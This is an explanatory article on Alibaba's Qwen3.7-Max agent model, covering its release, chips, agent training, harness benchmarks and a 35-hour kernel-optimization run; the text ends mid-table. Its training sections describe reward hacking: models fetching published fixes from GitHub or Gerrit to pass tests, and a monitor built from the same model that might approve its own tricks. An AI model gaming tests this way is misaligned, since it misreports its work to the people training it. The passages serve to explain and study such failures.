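# Qwen3.7-Max: Alibaba's May 2026 agent model, its 35-hour run and its fourth place on Code Arena

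## What is Qwen3.7-Max and how was it released?

Qwen3.7-Max is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in May 2026. Alibaba designed it as an agent, meaning a model that uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. At release, it could read and write only text. Customers use it over the internet and cannot download it. Two results drew most of the attention. Alibaba reported that the model had worked alone for 35 hours to speed up a program on an unfamiliar chip, and a few days later the model entered in fourth place, with 1,541 points, on Code Arena, a public ranking of models by the web pages they build.

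Alibaba's main businesses are e-commerce and cloud computing (renting out computing power and software over the internet). Its Qwen team develops the Qwen models, and its cloud division, Alibaba Cloud, sells access to them. Qwen is short for Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name of the model family, which debuted in 2023, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026).

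### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. It handles text in units called tokens. A common English word may be one token and a rare one several. Developers usually pay by the token, both for the text they send to a model and for the text they get back. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. For Qwen3.7-Max it is one million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words.

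Qwen3.7-Max has closed weights, meaning that Alibaba keeps the model's weights to itself. Weights are the long list of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what a model has learned. If a developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run, study and alter it. Customers use a closed model through a website or an API, which lets their own programs send it text and receive its replies.

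A language model alone can only produce text. To act, it needs a harness (Alibaba also says "scaffold"), the software that gives the model tools, passes the results back and keeps it running. Suppose a programmer reports that an online shop charges tax twice. The harness sends the model this complaint and a list of available commands. The model replies with a tool call, here a request to search the shop's code for the word "tax". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests one of the files, finds two functions that both add the tax, and requests an edit to remove one. It then requests a run of the shop's tests. One test fails because the receipt page relied on the deleted code, so the model makes a second edit and requests the tests again. They pass, and the model writes the programmer a short report.

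That is six tool calls, compared with the 1,158 the model made in the 35-hour run. Everything the tools return takes up room in the context window, so a long task needs either a large window or a way to discard old material without losing track of the task.

### What the model takes in, and what Alibaba offered it for

According to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the May versions accept and produce only text. An answer can be up to 131,072 tokens long, and the reasoning the model writes before it can be up to 262,144. Early guides often give a lower answer limit of 65,536 tokens, a number that also appears in a sample configuration in Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.7*.

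In that post Alibaba named four uses for the model, including coding, office work and long unattended tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps. The coding ranged from quick web page prototypes to changes across many files of a large program. For office work, Alibaba described using MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools) and having several agents share a job. In a demonstration, the model read a university's formatting rules for theses and applied them to a messy draft, correcting the margins, headings, table of contents and references through tool calls to an office program.

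The remaining item on the list, steady performance across different harnesses, is more a selling point than a use. Many programmers already work in a harness they like, such as Claude Code, which the American company Anthropic makes for its own models, or the independent OpenClaw. Alibaba's service accepts requests in Anthropic's format as well as OpenAI's, so a programmer can keep using Claude Code and switch it to Qwen3.7-Max by changing a few settings. Alibaba also makes its own harness, Qwen Code.

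Qwen3.7-Max handles only text, but an agent can still use tools that process images. In another demonstration from Alibaba Cloud, the model steered a four-legged robot through tool calls. A separate navigation model and a set of vision tools, which Alibaba had built with one of its Plus models, processed the camera images. Qwen3.7-Max presumably received only their results as text.

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, lists the model's parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. However, Alibaba did outline one stage of the training, and it promised further analysis in a technical report.

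### From preview to product

The public could try the model before Alibaba announced it. Arena is a website where visitors compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and developers often place early versions there. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that a preview of Qwen3.7-Max joined the text ranking on 14 May. On Monday 18 May, the Qwen team published a teaser for a "heavyweight" product that it would reveal that Wednesday. CnTechPost's *Alibaba hints Qwen3.7 AI model launch to step up AI race* identified the product as Qwen3.7, partly because the poster showed a capybara, Qwen's mascot. By then, anyone could use previews of Qwen3.7-Max and the cheaper Qwen3.7-Plus on Arena and on Alibaba's site, Qwen Chat.

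Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May at the Alibaba Cloud Summit in Hangzhou. The launch post listed the API as "coming soon" on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, the company's platform for selling access to models. Alibaba also wrote that the model would be available soon in a press release, which Zawya published as *Qwen3.7-Max, upgraded cloud infrastructure and model services, and new T-Head chips*. On 21 May, Qwen announced on X that the API was available.

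Arena added the model to Code Arena on 25 May and announced its fourth place on 26 May. Qwen (2026) shared the news within a day. Alibaba Cloud also announced on 26 May, at a conference in Singapore, that customers could use the model from its Singapore data centers.

Sources therefore differ on the release date. Most news reports give 20 May, the day of the summit. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, gives 21 May, the day Qwen announced the API. *Qwen3.7-Max*, from the model tracker TensorFeed, and a programmer's *Qwen 3.7 Max Developer Guide* (2026) both date the API's release to 19 May. Neither is a strong source, and that date is hard to reconcile with the launch post, which still listed the API as "coming soon" on 20 May.

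The likeliest explanation is that Alibaba had more than one version in circulation. The developer guide in fact calls its subject "Max-Preview", so 19 May may be the day on which an early version appeared in the API, with the finished one following on 21 May. Alibaba Cloud documents four versions:

| Version | Input | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Text | Always reasons before answering; tuned mainly for conversation, such as answering questions and creative writing |
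| 17 May 2026 | Text | Always reasons before answering; large improvements in coding and agent work |
| 20 May 2026 | Text | The version that customers get under the plain name "qwen3.7-max" |
| 8 June 2026 | Text, images, video | Adds an understanding of pictures and video |

The Qwen3.7-Max preview that joined Arena's text ranking was a model for conversation. The 17 May version took fourth place on Code Arena, so the votes behind that result do not strictly concern the version that Alibaba put on general sale. The model was text-only at launch, but since June customers have been able to choose a version that accepts images.

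### The chip and the server

At the summit, Alibaba presented the model as part of a larger offering. Liu Weiguang, a senior vice-president of the cloud unit, said the company was building "China's AI factory" and that no other AI and cloud company in the country operated every layer of the business, from chips and data centers to models and applications. Shen reported the speech in *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips* for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

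The chip was the Zhenwu M890, designed by Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. It is an AI accelerator, a processor built to do the enormous number of simple calculations needed to train and run a model. Alibaba (2026) said it had three times the performance of its predecessor, the Zhenwu 810E, and 144 gigabytes of memory. The older chip had 96 gigabytes, according to Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3*, and the speed at which chips exchange data rose only from 700 to 800 gigabytes per second. The threefold gain must therefore come mainly from faster calculation. Alibaba named no test behind the figure, so it is best read as the manufacturer's own rating.

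Memory matters especially for agents because, while a model runs, the accelerators have to hold both its weights and a running record of the text in the context window, and that record grows with every tool result. The M890 also supports number formats from 32 bits down to 4. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take less memory and the chip can process them faster, which lowers the cost of running a trained model.

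Alibaba makes its own chips partly for political reasons. Reuters described the M890 as part of an effort to build domestic alternatives to Nvidia's processors as the United States tightens export controls. Alibaba said T-Head had already shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips and had more than 400 outside customers, including carmakers and financial firms. Caixin Global (2026) reported that another chip, the V900, is due in 2027.

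Alibaba sells the M890's computing power through the Panjiu AL128, a server that fits 128 accelerators into one rack. A separate T-Head chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, connects the accelerators, up to 64 of them at full speed, so that they can work together on one large model. Alibaba says the design suits agents, which strain a data center differently from people. Agents send requests in rapid, unpredictable bursts, whereas a person types a question and reads the answer. The server was initially for the Chinese market, where companies could use it through Bailian, the Chinese name for Model Studio, according to Zawya.

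The 35-hour run tied the hardware to the model. Alibaba carried it out on M890 chips, so the same demonstration advertised both products.

### The Qwen line up to May 2026

In the name Qwen3.7-Max, 3.7 is the generation and Max marks the largest and most capable model in it. When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025, it described all the models as open source, as Fortune (2025) reported. But from late 2025 up to the release of Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest Qwen models had closed weights, while the smaller ones mostly stayed open. The Qwen3.5 series came out in early 2026 with eight open models by Alibaba Cloud's count, the largest with 397 billion parameters, followed by a preview of a Max model. In the Qwen3.6 generation that spring, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Alibaba kept the Max preview and the Plus model closed and published the weights of two less capable models, with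 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Qwen3.7-Max also had closed weights. Qwen3.7-Plus, which Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-plus* presents as the cost-effective choice, could handle images from the start and reached its finished version on 26 May. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and Qwen4-Max on 16 November (Singh, *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, 2026).

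## How was it trained to work as an agent?

Alibaba Cloud's launch post outlined only one stage of Qwen3.7-Max's training, the one that taught it to act as an agent. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which the Qwen team published earlier, gives a fuller account of a smaller open-weight coding model. It gives a good idea of the steps, though Alibaba may have changed some since.

### Learning from attempts

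Training on text alone teaches a model what bug reports and repairs look like, but gives it no practice at getting from one to the other through dozens of tool calls. Reinforcement learning provides that practice. The model attempts a task, and a verifier (a program or another model) checks the result to determine the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

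In the example of the online shop that charges tax twice, the training system starts a fresh copy of the shop's code. The model searches, edits and runs commands until it signals that the job is done. The system then runs tests that the model never had access to. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't.

A single reward means little, because the task may have been easy. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model try each task several times and compares the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing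 from the task. Alibaba has not disclosed whether it used GRPO or another method for Qwen3.7-Max.

Models often fail hard tasks completely. Surge AI, which sells training data, saw this when it trained two open Qwen3.5 models with pass-or-fail rewards. Given four attempts at each task, the larger model earned a reward on only 16.8% of tasks and the smaller one on 2.4%. When Surge AI instead gave partial credit for each requirement an attempt met, the larger model's share rose to 82.7%. Partial credit gives a model more to learn from, but it also lets the model earn rewards without finishing the task.

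For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team rewarded the final result and added two penalties, one for attempts that ran past a maximum number of turns and one for each malformed tool call. The team applied the second penalty only to the tokens at fault, so that one malformed call did not count against the rest of a good repair. During this training, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

This training needs a huge supply of tasks with reliable checks. The team took repairs that programmers had published on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and separated each into the broken program, the fix and the tests. An agent then built a working copy of the program and a checking script that had to fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The team also created about 800,000 more tasks by planting bugs in working programs.

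Attempts vary greatly in length, so a training system that waits for the slowest leaves chips idle. Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 launch post, *Qwen3.5*, describes a system that runs attempts and weight adjustments at the same time on separate machines. Some attempts therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the system limits how outdated that version can be. Alibaba said this and other changes made training three to five times faster.

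### Mixing tasks, harnesses and verifiers

Each training case for Qwen3.7-Max combined a task, a harness and a verifier, which Alibaba could swap independently. For example, with 100 tasks, five harnesses and three verifiers, Alibaba could build 1,500 cases from 108 parts, and a sixth harness would add 300 more. The real number would be lower because not every verifier suits every task, but new combinations take little extra work. Alibaba also counted different versions of one harness as separate harnesses.

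Varying the parts reduces how often tricks earn a reward. If one verifier for the tax task only checks whether a sample receipt shows the right total, the model could pass by writing that total into the receipt page and leaving the faulty calculation alone. Verifiers that place other orders would catch this. A trick that fools one verifier in three earns a reward a third of the time, while a real repair earns it every time. The protection is weaker on tasks that the model cannot yet solve, because a trick that works a third of the time still earns more than an honest attempt that fails.

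Harnesses present a similar problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a rival coding model, says that a model trained with only one harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. For example, it may come to rely on a search command with a particular name, or on seeing a whole file at once. The Qwen team had earlier found that training on records from one harness improved results under that harness but carried over poorly to others. The team also tested internally whether models could follow the tool-call formats of five harnesses. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 100% on one format and zero on another, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which had trained on many formats, ranged from 83% to 98%.

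*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside evidence for varying the harness. The researchers divided a harness into five components: the instructions to the model, the tools, the format of returned results, the handling of old context and the prescribed order of work. Three versions of each component gave 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on 18 of them, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two components appeared equally often. They then tested the models under Claude Code, which was not used in training. The smallest model averaged 37.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 28.6 after training on a single harness.

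The gain came with little loss under the original harness, where a larger model's score fell by only 0.19 points. But when Bai and colleagues spread the same amount of training over all 243 harnesses, the model did worse than with the 18, even though it had practiced on harnesses used in part of the test. The study therefore supports Alibaba's general idea, but it also shows that a large number of combinations doesn't prove the training was good.

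### Environment scaling

An environment is everything the model deals with during an attempt, including the task, the tools, the files and the check at the end. Alibaba calls training on more environments, and more varied ones, "environment scaling", and began doing it with Qwen3.5. Alibaba Cloud attributed most of that generation's gains in the later stages of training to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive" (RL is reinforcement learning). The team focused on making environments harder and more general, and avoided tuning the model for particular benchmarks.

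Alibaba said it had improved the quality and diversity of the training environments for Qwen3.7. It also lengthened some of the tasks. In training games it called "Dynamic Cumulative Survival Games", the model had to maintain a strategy over more than a thousand decisions and learn from the results of earlier ones.

The main evidence is a chart of the model's average rank on eight benchmarks as the number of training environments grew. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* describes the model passing three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek V4 Pro Max, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and ending just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Alibaba added that none of the benchmark environments had appeared in training. If so, the model learned skills that apply beyond its training tasks. Outsiders cannot confirm Alibaba's claim because the company has not published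 a list of the training environments.

Average rank is also a poor measure of how much a model improved. Suppose three rivals score 70.0, 70.2 and 70.4 on a benchmark. A model that goes from 69.9 to 70.5 rises from fourth place to first, while one that goes from 50 to 69 stays fourth. The chart shows that Qwen3.7-Max overtook its rivals, but you need the scores to see how much it improved.

Alibaba also made the stronger claim that gains on any subset of the benchmarks reliably predicted gains on the rest, and took this as a sign of general ability. This is reasonable, since a model that had only learned the quirks of one benchmark should not improve equally on the others. But gains can also rise together because several benchmarks test much the same skill, or because something else in the training improved at the same time. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how strong the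 correlation was and what Alibaba held constant as it added environments. The launch post includes neither, and Alibaba deferred the details to an "upcoming technical report".

As of early December 2026, that report does not appear to have come out. Alibaba had also promised one in February, for Qwen3.5. The Batch's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted in August that the successor to Qwen3.7-Max had no technical report either, although Alibaba's release notes described its training in slightly more detail. For Qwen3.8-Max, the company varied task length, file complexity and the harness, and kept the mix of tasks and harnesses balanced within each training batch. This suggests that Alibaba kept the basic method and paid more attention to balance, which was also what mattered in the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

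### Does it work equally well in any harness?

Alibaba tested the finished model under three agent harnesses, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes. It used two of its own benchmarks: QwenClawBench, which has 100 tasks resembling what people ask of OpenClaw, and CoWorkBench, which has long professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Depending on the harness, Qwen3.7-Max scored between 64.3 and 70.7 on QwenClawBench and between 66.0 and 68.3 on CoWorkBench.

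Sources give different impressions of whether Qwen3.7-Max beat Claude Opus 4.6 on QwenClawBench. The Decoder, which reproduced the chart, reported that it did. Alibaba Cloud claimed less in the text of its post, listing the model's 64.3 among three results "closely approaching" those of Opus 4.6. Both can be right, because 64.3 was the model's lowest score and it did considerably better in its best harness. On CoWorkBench the two models were about level. Alibaba Cloud's main results table gave Qwen3.7-Max 67.2, and Opus 4.6 had 68.2. Alibaba's charts therefore support a lead on one in-house benchmark, but not a general lead over Opus 4.6 as an agent.

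Alibaba called the performance consistent "regardless of the harness". That description fits CoWorkBench, where scores varied by 2.3 points, better than QwenClawBench, where they varied by 6.4. Some of the larger range may be noise. On a pass-or-fail test of 100 tasks, a model that succeeds two times in three would typically score four or five points above or below its true level by chance.

The scoring can also magnify small differences. As Skylenage's *QwenClawBench* explains, some tasks combine automatic checks with a score from a Claude model acting as judge. If the automatic score falls below 75%, the judge's score counts as zero. With the benchmark's example weights (0.6 for the checks and 0.4 for the judge) and a judge's score of 95%, an automatic score of 76% gives a total of about 84%, while 74% gives about 44%. A minor change in how a harness presents a file could push a task's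 automatic score below the 75% threshold.

In late May, AgentScope's *PawBench* (2026) ran nine models through the same 150 tasks in three harnesses. This was not an independent check, because AgentScope is an Alibaba project with its own harness, QwenPaw.

| Model | Average | Range | QwenPaw | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview | 74.9 | 10.3 | 78.9 | 77.2 | 68.5 |
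| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.1 | 5.4 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 73.8 | 5.2 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.6 | 1.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 67.7 |

Here Qwen3.7-Max's scores varied much less between harnesses than those of the previous Max model's preview, but no less than those of Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba had used to show how much a less broadly trained model's scores could vary. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher average and a smaller range. The averages are a little unfair to Qwen3.7-Max, because some tasks involved images and it could read only text. Its results under Hermes and OpenClaw were almost identical, and nearly all of its range came from a higher score in Alibaba's own harness. The training may well have made the model more adaptable than the previous Max, but the choice of harness still mattered.

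### A model that checks for cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. For software tasks taken from GitHub, an obvious way to do this is to download the fix that programmers have already published online. A model that does so will pass every test and earn the full reward, and training will then make it more likely to do it again.

The Qwen team had run into this problem with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team removed later versions of each program from the training computers, but as the model improved, it learned to reconnect to GitHub and fetch them. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team could not cut it off. Instead, it blocked any tool call that contained both a link to the program's GitHub page and a download command such as "git" or "curl". After reading a number of attempts, the team concluded that it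 had effectively eliminated the cheating.

A rule like this covers only the routes its makers thought of. A search for GitHub links, for example, would miss a copy of the same fix on Gerrit, a system in which programmers review each other's changes. For the later training, Alibaba used Qwen3.7-Max itself to look for new routes. The model retrieved records of training attempts, replayed them and looked for suspicious patterns. It turned these into detection rules, tested the rules, searched for counterexamples and revised them.

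According to The Decoder's description of Alibaba's chart, the model reviewed 13,952 attempts and made 11,196 tool calls over 86 hours. It added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases, or 11.6% of the attempts. The rules covered tricks such as copying source files from elsewhere, searching Gerrit and opening the direct web address of a fix. The model made fewer tool calls than there were attempts, so it cannot have used tools to investigate each one separately, and presumably sorted most of them using the rules.

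If the flags were right, about one attempt in nine was cheating, which is a lot. Alibaba wrote that the model had flagged the cases "accurately", but it published no rate of false alarms and no estimate of how many cases the model missed. If one flag in ten was wrong, about 160 honest attempts counted as cheating, and if the system withheld their rewards, the model would learn to avoid legitimate steps such as downloading documentation. If 2% of the 12,334 unflagged attempts were hacks, the system would have rewarded roughly 250 hacks. To measure these rates, Alibaba could have had people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged attempts, or planted known tricks and counted how many the model caught. Alibaba's search for counterexamples suggests that it paid attention to false alarms, but it gave no results.

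The chart also doesn't show whether cheating became rarer, because it plots the running total of detected cases, which can only rise. That total rose further with each new rule. A falling rate of cheating among new attempts would have been better evidence that the monitor worked.

Another worry is that the monitor and the model under training were versions of the same model. If Qwen3.7-Max does not recognize a shortcut as cheating, it may both take the shortcut and approve it. Training would then favor the tricks that the monitor misses. This risk is fairly small for downloaded answers, because the record includes the command that fetched the file. It is greater for subtler hacks, such as code that handles only the tested cases, because the monitor has to judge what the programmer wanted. Alibaba's examples all involve finding an existing answer, so they provide little evidence of how well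 the monitor handled harder cases.

The monitor wrote its findings as explicit rules, so engineers could read, test and correct them, which is harder with a model that only gives verdicts. Alibaba could also have added a checker from another developer. It did this for one of its benchmarks, KernelBench, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to look for hacking in programs written for AI chips. An outside model can also miss hacks, but it is less likely to miss the same ones as Alibaba's own model.

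Alibaba has since handed more of the training process to its models. *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026) describes a month-long experiment in which Qwen3.8-Max went through 33 automated cycles of improving its own training. In these cycles, the model designed the process, checked the data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. With so few people involved, an error that the model cannot detect in its own work could carry over from one cycle to the next.

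## What did the model do in its 35-hour run?

The 35-hour run was a single programming job. Alibaba asked Qwen3.7-Max to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on an AI chip. The kernel, Extend Attention, is part of SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to run language models for their customers. By Alibaba's measurements, the model's final version of the kernel was on average ten times as fast as SGLang's.

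### What attention computes

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it use earlier text when it processes a token. In the sentence "The shop charged tax twice because it called two functions", the model has to connect "it" with "the shop". To do this, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. Roughly, the value holds the information a token can pass on, the key describes that information, and the query describes what information to look for in other tokens.

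The developers of SGLang break the calculation into three steps. The model first scores the current token's query against the key of each token so far. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and finally uses those weights to average the values. As a formula:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query of the current token, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of each key. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products.

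Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.25, closest to the value of the token with the highest score. A real model works with much longer lists and repeats the calculation in dozens of layers. Each layer runs it in many parallel units called heads, each with its own queries.

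### The KV cache

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value (KV) cache, which takes up much of an accelerator's memory during long tasks.

SGLang's main idea was to reuse this store across requests. When *SGLang* (2023) introduced the program, most comparable systems recomputed the cache for every request. SGLang kept the cache after a request had finished, in a tree organized by the opening words of the text. A later request that began with the same words could use the stored entries. When memory ran out, SGLang deleted the entries that had gone unused the longest.

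This helps agents in particular because, as PyTorch notes, successive tool calls often share a long history. If the agent repairing the online shop has built up 30,000 tokens of history and a test run adds 500 more, a cache lets the model compute keys and values for only the 500. But the model still has to compare each of the 500 new queries with all 30,000 stored keys, because the detail that matters could be anywhere in the history. Extend Attention handles this step, in which new tokens extend a stored opening called the prefix.

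In Alibaba's test, the prefix had up to 32,000 entries, and there were probably only a few new tokens at a time. The test used multi-token prediction (MTP), in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them. The full model normally produces one token per pass, but it can check several guesses in a single pass, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind another open-source program for running models. The number of guesses varies. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, describes a setup in which a small model proposes six tokens at a time.

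The amount of computation attention needs therefore depends mostly on the length of the prefix. Each new token takes roughly 16 times as much attention computation with a 16,000-token prefix as with a 1,000-token prefix, according to vLLM (2026).

### Why memory sets the speed

Alibaba Cloud described the kernel as "memory-bound", meaning that the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. This is because the chip does little arithmetic for each byte it reads. If each key and each value has 128 numbers of two bytes each, the chip has to read 512 bytes to use one cached entry. It then does roughly 256 arithmetic operations for the score and another 256 for the weighted average, or one operation per byte. If it checks four guessed tokens together, it does four operations per byte.

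Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 300 such operations in the time it takes to read a byte from its main memory. At four operations per byte, its arithmetic units would be busy just over 1% of the time. Many models let several heads share the same keys and values, which raises that figure several times over, but the units are still idle most of the time.

At 512 bytes per entry, a prefix of 32,000 entries takes up about 16 megabytes. A model with 60 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer would have to read nearly 8 gigabytes each time it checked a handful of guessed tokens. When the chip serves many customers at once, it can read the model's weights once for all of them, but it has to read a separate cache for each customer's history.

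Trimming the arithmetic therefore does little to speed up such a kernel. To run faster, the kernel has to avoid reading the same data twice and keep data flowing from memory without gaps. Delays also matter more here than in many other calculations, because the model can't start on the next tokens until it has finished checking the current ones.

### What the model started with

SGLang's version of the kernel was written in Triton, a programming language for AI chips. A Triton programmer describes operations on whole blocks of numbers, and a compiler (a program that translates code into a chip's instructions) works out many of the details. This makes it easier to use the same kernel on different makes of chip. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, four IBM researchers (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) set out to show that attention written only in Triton could run efficiently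 across platforms without low-level tuning by hand. Portable code can still run much slower than a particular chip allows, so what a tenfold gain means depends partly on how much speed SGLang's code left unused on Alibaba's chip.

Alibaba ran the job on one of its cloud machines with T-Head's ZW-M890 accelerators. The model started with only a description of the task, SGLang's existing code and an evaluation script for testing new versions. It had no manual for the chip, no example kernels written for it and no profiling data (measurements of where a program spends its time). Alibaba Cloud said that the model had never seen this type of chip in training.

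The missing manual mattered because fast kernels depend on details of the hardware. For example, each core of an AI chip has a small amount of fast memory close by, and a kernel should load blocks of data that nearly fill it. The core has to keep stopping to fetch more data if the blocks are too small, and the kernel may fail to run if they are too large. Someone with a manual can look up the limit, but the model had to infer details like this from error messages and timings.

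### Writing, testing and redesigning

Alibaba described the work only in outline. It said the model wrote and compiled kernels, fixed those that failed or gave wrong answers, and used profiling to find what was slowing them down. In the usual cycle for this kind of work, the model writes a new version and compiles it. If that fails, it reads the error message and tries again. If it succeeds, the evaluation script can run the new kernel and compare its output with a known correct result. The two may differ slightly because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total. A kernel that skipped part of the prefix would usually give a clearly different answer.

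Once a version is correct, its running time shows whether the change helped. If it didn't, a profiler can help explain why. It might show that most cores had no work, or that they kept waiting for data. These problems need different fixes, so with the profiler's results the model doesn't have to try changes at random.

Over about 35 hours, the model made 1,158 tool calls and 432 kernel evaluations, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes as test runs of candidate code. On average, it made a tool call every two minutes or slightly less and ran an evaluation just under every five minutes. If each evaluation took one call, that left 726 calls for reading files, editing, compiling and profiling.

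Other systems of this kind work at a similar or faster pace. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that changes a single kernel file, runs a fixed program to check and time the result, and keeps the change only if it helps. Each round takes about 90 seconds, so the agent could run about 1,400 rounds in 35 hours. The system was modeled on a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent ran 700 experiments on training code in two days, or about one every four minutes. That agent found 20 improvements, one for every 35 experiments. Alibaba did not say how many of Qwen3.7-Max's 432 evaluations led to a faster kernel.

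The model's context window holds one million tokens. Over 1,158 tool calls, that allows about 860 tokens per call for the model's reasoning, the command and its output. The source code of a kernel can easily take several thousand. For agent tasks, Alibaba also recommends a setting that keeps all of the model's earlier reasoning in its input, which fills the window faster. Unless most of the calls were very short, the harness must have removed or summarized older material during the run. Alibaba did not name the harness or describe how it managed the context.

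### What did the redesigns change?

Alibaba published a chart of the model's progress, with a caption that includes the phrase "key structural transitions". In the accompanying text, Alibaba said the model had redesigned the kernel several times but did not describe the designs. According to reports on the chart, one of the changes was splitting the prefix cache, a well-known way to speed up this kind of calculation.

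An AI chip has many cores that work at the same time (an H100 has 132), and a kernel has to divide its work among them. A simple method is to give each core one head and one block of new tokens. This works well for long new text. For example, with 4,000 new tokens in blocks of 64, a layer with 32 heads has about 2,000 pieces of work, enough to keep every core busy. But four guessed tokens fit into a single block, so for one customer the same layer has only 32 pieces of work, and 100 of the 132 cores are idle. Each of the other 32 has to go through all 32,000 cached entries alone, and together they may not request data fast enough to use the full speed of the memory.

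Splitting the prefix solves this. If the kernel cuts it into four chunks of 8,000 entries, there are 128 pieces of work instead of 32, and each takes about a quarter as long. The weights in the attention formula depend on the scores of all the tokens, but each core now processes only some of them, so each core returns two totals, the sum of its exponentials and the sum of its values after each is multiplied by its exponential.

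In the earlier example with three tokens, one core could take the first two and another the third. The first core's totals would be 10.11 and 128.3, and the second's would be 1 and 30. Adding the matching totals and dividing gives (128.3 + 30) / (10.11 + 1), or about 14.25, the same answer as before. A real kernel also has to rescale the totals so that the exponentials don't become too large to store.

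Splitting adds work, because the cores have to write down their partial results and something has to combine them. With a short prefix, this extra work can take more time than splitting saves, so the best number of chunks depends on the length of the text. Customers' histories vary widely in length, but many kernels split them all into the same number of chunks. HPC-Ops, a set of kernels from the Chinese company Tencent, adapts the division to the requests without changing the calculation itself. On Nvidia's H20 chip, this made attention up to 2.95 times as fast as Tencent's own fixed division, according to LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026).

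It isn't clear what else Qwen3.7-Max changed. One likely candidate is reading each part of the cache once and using it for all the guessed tokens and all the heads that share it. If four tokens and four heads need the same keys, an inefficient kernel may fetch them 16 times. Another is loading the next block of data while the core is still working on the current one, so that neither the memory nor the arithmetic units sit idle.

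A third is to start fewer kernels. Each start takes a small fixed amount of time, which hardly matters for a long calculation but can be a large part of a very short one. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), by a team that tuned a model for AMD's chips, calls this overhead easy to miss. For example, if separate kernels compute the chunks and combine them, merging the two saves one start per layer each time the model runs.

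The model could also have tailored its kernel to the input sizes in the test. SGLang's code has to work for many models and text lengths, whereas a kernel for a few known cases can leave out checks and use block sizes that suit those cases. In *KernelShift* (2026), a later study of how well agents adapt kernels to new hardware, Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, wrote kernels that each handled only one fixed input size. For two small language models, these kernels ran 1.45 and 1.62 times as fast as those in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The researchers cautioned that this did not show that agents were generally better engineers than the people who write such libraries.

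Redesigns like these tend to matter more than small adjustments. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a team used agents to write kernels for a contest on Nvidia's B200 chips. Its best kernels ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the standard ones, depending on the task, and the largest gains came from restructuring kernels to suit the hardware. The team also let agents work entirely on their own, as Alibaba did, but those kernels were slower than the ones people had helped develop.

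### How the speed improved

*The Stack Completes*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, gives the most detailed account of the timing. The right-hand column below converts its figures into running times for a calculation that takes SGLang's kernel 100 microseconds.

| Stage of the run | Speedup | Running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
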